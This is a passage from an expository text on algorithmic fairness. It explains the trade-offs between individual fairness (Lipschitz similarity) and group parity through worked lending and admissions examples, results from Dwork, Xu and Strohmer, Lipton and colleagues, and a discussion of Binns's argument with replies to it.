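Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise they called fair affirmative action. It imposes parity between S and T and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes that condition when comparing a member of S with a member of T.

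1. Match each member of S with one or more members of T. The matches must cover T evenly and keep the total distance as small as possible, and similar members of S must have similar matches.
2. Find the best classifier for T alone, subject to the Lipschitz condition, counting the lender's gains and losses on the matched members of S as well. Each member of S then gets the average chances of their matches.

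In the example with distance 1, the 10 high scorers in S are matched with high scorers in T. Because T has few low scorers, each low scorer in S is matched eight-ninths with high scorers in T and one-ninth with low scorers. If the lender offers its better loan to every high scorer in T and to none of the low scorers, 90% of T gets the offer. In S, high scorers are certain to get it and low scorers have about an 89% chance, so on average 90% of S gets it too.

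A low scorer in S now has an 89% chance of the better loan, while a low scorer in T with the same record has no chance. Dwork and colleagues proved that the worst such violation for each member of S, averaged over the group, can't exceed the average distance in the matching. Here both are 0.8, so the compromise can be as unequal between groups as the limit allows.

Matching at the smallest total distance still prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, because it pairs strong members of S with strong members of T. If the lender only had to satisfy parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group, it could reach the same 90% of S by offering the better loan to the 90 low scorers and refusing it to the 10 high scorers.

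One reason to relax only the comparisons between groups is that information about those distances may be less reliable. Another is that a metric may not reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop. If so, the strongest members of S resemble the strongest members of T more than their records suggest, and the regulator could instead change the metric until the earthmover distance is small. Dwork and colleagues left open how to handle protected groups that overlap, such as women and an ethnic minority.

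### Correcting a finished model

The same conflict arises when a developer forces parity on an existing model. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that pursue both aims. It considers the correction that changes a model's scores as little as possible while making them independent of the protected characteristic. If the original scores differ by group, this correction has to give different scores to some people from different groups who originally had the same score.

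Suppose two groups are equally large, with group A's scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 and group B's from 0.2 to 0.6. The smallest correction that equalizes the two distributions lowers every score in A by 0.1 and raises every score in B by 0.1, so that both run from 0.3 to 0.7. An applicant from A and an applicant from B who both had 0.5 now have 0.4 and 0.6. The distance between their original scores is 0, so the Lipschitz condition forbids any difference between their new scores, even if all distances are multiplied by a large constant. A correction that ignored group membership could reach parity only by destroying information, for instance by giving everyone a score of 0.5.

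A smaller correction doesn't remove the problem. Xu and Strohmer (2024) proved in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that, under mild assumptions, every correction with the best trade-off between accuracy and parity violates the Lipschitz condition, unless the scores already satisfied parity.

A looser version of similar treatment allows a partial correction. It requires that people whose original scores are less than ε apart end up less than δ apart. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the developer can make a quarter of the full correction. Applicants from different groups with equal original scores then end up 0.05 apart, and the gap between the groups' averages falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Xu and Strohmer proved that some partial correction is always possible when ε is smaller than δ.

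These proofs assume that the distance between two people doesn't depend on their groups. If the metric instead treated a B applicant with 0.5 as equivalent to an A applicant with 0.7, the full correction would fare better, because it gives both of them 0.6. Mathematics alone therefore can't show whether the correction wrongs anyone.

### Reaching parity through proxies

Some developers try to avoid treating people with equal scores differently by using the protected characteristic only in training. Lipton and colleagues tested such a method on simulated hiring, where it favored applicants with long hair, and on real applications.

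One experiment used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. To simulate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. An ordinary model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. The method being tested raised this to 78%, relying on features such as country and field of interest that weakly indicated gender. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features were typical of men.

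*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model favours people in fields that more women have chosen, such as human–computer interaction, and penalises people in fields such as machine learning. Entering a male-dominated field then lowers a woman's chances, which may reinforce the original imbalance.

Lipton and colleagues compared this with openly using a different cut-off for each group. They proved that separate cut-offs give the most accurate decisions for any required level of parity. Once the number of people to accept from each group is fixed, the most accurate choice is to accept the highest-rated people in each. A rule that can't use group membership may have to reject some of them.

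They also compared the approaches on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The separate cut-offs have the same accuracy as the method in the middle column.

| Prediction | Ordinary model | Group used only in training | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
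| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The poor income and credit results are partly due to the algorithm, which uses an approximate search for the best rule. The theorem is stronger evidence because it applies to every method that does not use group membership at prediction time.

Separate cut-offs fail the twin test because a woman and a man with the same score can get different decisions. But within each group, nobody loses a place to someone with a lower score, and a developer can set the cut-offs so that no member of the disadvantaged group is worse off. Using proxies hides the unequal treatment between groups and adds arbitrary treatment within them. This is a good argument against proxies, but it does not show that the law permits separate cut-offs.

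### Measured trade-offs

Similar problems arise with equalised odds. One standard method sets two cut-offs for each group, refusing everyone below the lower one, approving everyone above the upper one and drawing lots in between. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to American credit scores. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of approval as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability that no white applicant received.

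Small and colleagues replaced the lottery's fixed chance with one that rises smoothly with the score, and limited how steeply it can rise. On the credit data and COMPAS, this made treatment more consistent while preserving accuracy and equalised odds. However, they count any two people from different groups as dissimilar, so the improvement applies to consistency within groups, much like the compromise by Dwork and colleagues.

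*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) describes another correction, which trains a detector to find members of the disadvantaged group who would probably have received a better prediction if they had belonged to the other group. The method gives these people that better prediction and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Lohia and colleagues tested it on six tasks using census, credit and COMPAS data, repeating each test with 25 random splits.

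Two older correction methods, designed only to meet group criteria, sometimes increased the share of people whose prediction depended on their group. The new method never did, and it also brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together with little loss of accuracy. But one of the older methods came closer to equal rates in five of the six tasks.

The new method can serve both aims because it corrects direct discrimination, which violates similar treatment and widens the gap between groups. It would not change the redlining bank's decisions, because the bank passes the twin test and the detector would find nobody. The measured trade-off therefore depends on both the method and the source of the gap.

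Most methods in the review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues instead work during training. A typical one minimises

prediction error + λ_G · (gap between groups) + λ_I · (inconsistency between similar people).

The developer chooses the weights λ_G and λ_I, and can vary them to see how much of one aim must be given up for the other. The review found little guidance on choosing them. The evidence is also limited. Of the 16 works the review lists, nine use the same census dataset, and only nine have public code. Only one systematically analyses how fairness and accuracy trade off against the amount of computation required.

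### Binns's case against a conflict of principle

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues that trade-offs between the two do not reflect competing principles. He imagines an employer whose model favours men. After the employer corrects it, a male applicant does not get an interview and complains that women with very similar qualifications did. The man seems to appeal to individual fairness and the women to group fairness.

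Binns thinks the man's appeal to consistency settles little, because egalitarian concerns can already shape which applicants count as similar. Luck egalitarians, for example, think that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they could not control. A college that agrees with them might consider an applicant who took an exam in her second language better qualified than one who got the same mark in his first language. This judgement compares two individuals, but it also corrects for a disadvantage that many people share.

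Group criteria can likewise express either view of a disparity. Binns pairs the criteria as follows.

| Assumed source of the disparity | Individual criterion | Group criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Suppose a bank's records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. The bank discovers that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that more women than men were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it decides that these unjust circumstances explain the whole difference, it can adjust women's records before measuring similarity or require parity. Either way, a man may lose a loan to a woman whose unadjusted record is worse. If the bank finds no such injustice, it can leave the records unadjusted or require only that its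 scores be equally well calibrated for both sexes.

The usual conflict is between an individual metric based on unadjusted records, which accepts the disparity between groups, and statistical parity, which corrects for injustice. The reverse conflict occurs when the individual criterion corrects for injustice and the group criterion accepts the disparity. Two group criteria can also conflict, as calibration and equal false positive rates did in the COMPAS dispute. Binns concludes that the important disagreement is about what caused the disparity.

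*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also describes the two families as complementary. Benítez-Peña and colleagues are less optimistic and see "deeper normative tensions" behind the incompatibility results, although they acknowledge Binns's view.

### Two views of the records

Binns connects his argument to *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the features it can record. A college may want applicants with perseverance, for example, but have only their answers to a survey about it. The paper describes two worldviews about how the features relate to the qualities.

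Under "what you see is what you get", the records are essentially accurate. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same real qualities, so any large difference between their records is a distortion. People can also adopt "we're all equal" as a moral choice. For example, a college might accept that two groups now differ in preparation but refuse to count a difference caused by bad schools.

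Friedler and colleagues proved that treating people with similar records similarly is fair under the first worldview, and that equalising outcomes between groups avoids discrimination under the second. Each approach fails under the other worldview. To see why, suppose a college in the example of the finished model admits everyone with a score of at least 0.5. It admits 75% of group A and 25% of group B without a correction, and half of each group with the full correction.

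The correction is unfair if the records are accurate, because it admits a B applicant with a real score of 0.45 and rejects an A applicant with 0.55. But if the groups are really equal, leaving the scores alone is discriminatory, because it makes A's members three times as likely to get in for no good reason.

The choice also depends on when the college thinks people should start from an equal position. "We're all equal" may be the natural assumption if it cares about potential at birth, while "what you see is what you get" may suit it better if it cares about achievement at the time of application, unless the test is biased. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students.

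Records can also exaggerate a real difference. Suppose A's real advantage is 0.1 but the records show 0.2. The right correction is then 0.05 each way, and the college should admit 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B. Neither similar treatment on the recorded scores nor full parity gives that result. These rates are closer to meeting Žliobaitė's justified-difference condition, which requires the gap to be only as large as the legitimate reasons for it.

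### Judging each case on its own merits

Defenders of individual fairness might reply that it treats people as individuals, while group criteria treat them as group members. Binns calls the underlying ideal "individual justice" and traces it to another of Aristotle's remarks, that there are matters on which no general statement can be right. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. The US Supreme Court appealed to "the unique personality each of us possesses" in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000).

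A model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition does not meet this ideal. It gives everyone with the same recorded features the same chance, based on how earlier people with similar features behaved. If Ana's short credit history has an innocent explanation that is not in the data, the model cannot take it into account. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as another kind of generalisation about groups, though much smaller ones.

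Its reliance on generalisation counts against individual fairness only for someone who rejects generalisation itself. More detailed records can make generalisations less crude, and human judges also draw on earlier cases. But this reliance does undermine the claim that individual fairness has a special connection to respect for individuals. Someone who insists on fully individual judgement has a reason to let a person review the model's decisions, or not to use a predictive model at all.

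### Replies to Binns

Binns is right that both families of criteria can express egalitarian concerns, but the criteria he pairs are not equivalent. In the earlier example about reoffending, men and women with previous convictions have identical records, but 40% of the men and 28% of the women reoffend. If a court attributes this difference to personal choices, Binns's table allows it to use a metric based on unadjusted records or to require equal calibration. The metric puts these men and women at distance 0, so they must get the same score. That score can't be equally well calibrated for both sexes, because the men reoffend more often. Binns thinks an equally calibrated model is unlikely to favour a woman over a man with the same record, but in this example it has to. So even a court that knows exactly what causes the disparity may have to choose between individual and group fairness.

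Adjusting a metric by group can also misjudge individuals. Binns imagines a college that decides disadvantage has cost one group an average of 100 points on the SAT, and therefore treats a member with 1500 like someone from the other group with 1600. A member who had private tutoring gets the same adjustment as one who worked at night to support a family, while a poor applicant from the other group gets none. If the college had data on those circumstances, it could adjust for them directly, which would serve the egalitarian aim better. Without the data, it has to accept a correction that is right on average but wrong for some people.

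Binns also argues that an applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower unadjusted score has a complaint only if they reject the assumption behind the adjustment. But they may well reject it, and the college often can't prove them wrong because, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out, the real values typically can't be measured.

A decision-maker that is unsure which worldview is right must therefore choose which people to put at risk of an unfair decision. Suppose A and B each have 200 applicants. If the college leaves the scores unchanged and the groups are equal, it wrongly rejects 50 members of B. If it fully corrects the scores and the records were accurate, it wrongly rejects 50 members of A. If it corrects halfway, it wrongly rejects 25 people, from A if the records were accurate and from B if the groups are equal. Correcting halfway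 halves the largest possible number of wrongful rejections, but guarantees that some people are wrongly rejected under either worldview.

If the college thinks one worldview is much more likely, it can give that one more weight. It might also decide that wrongly rejecting members of a group with a history of exclusion is worse than wrongly rejecting members of the other group. This is a moral judgement about how to distribute the risk of error, and people who agree on egalitarian principles can still disagree about it. Binns accepts that developers cannot avoid contestable assumptions, and suggests that some may decide not to use a model. Without a model, though, a college with more applicants than places would still have to reject people, and an admissions officer would still have to decide how far to trust the same test scores.
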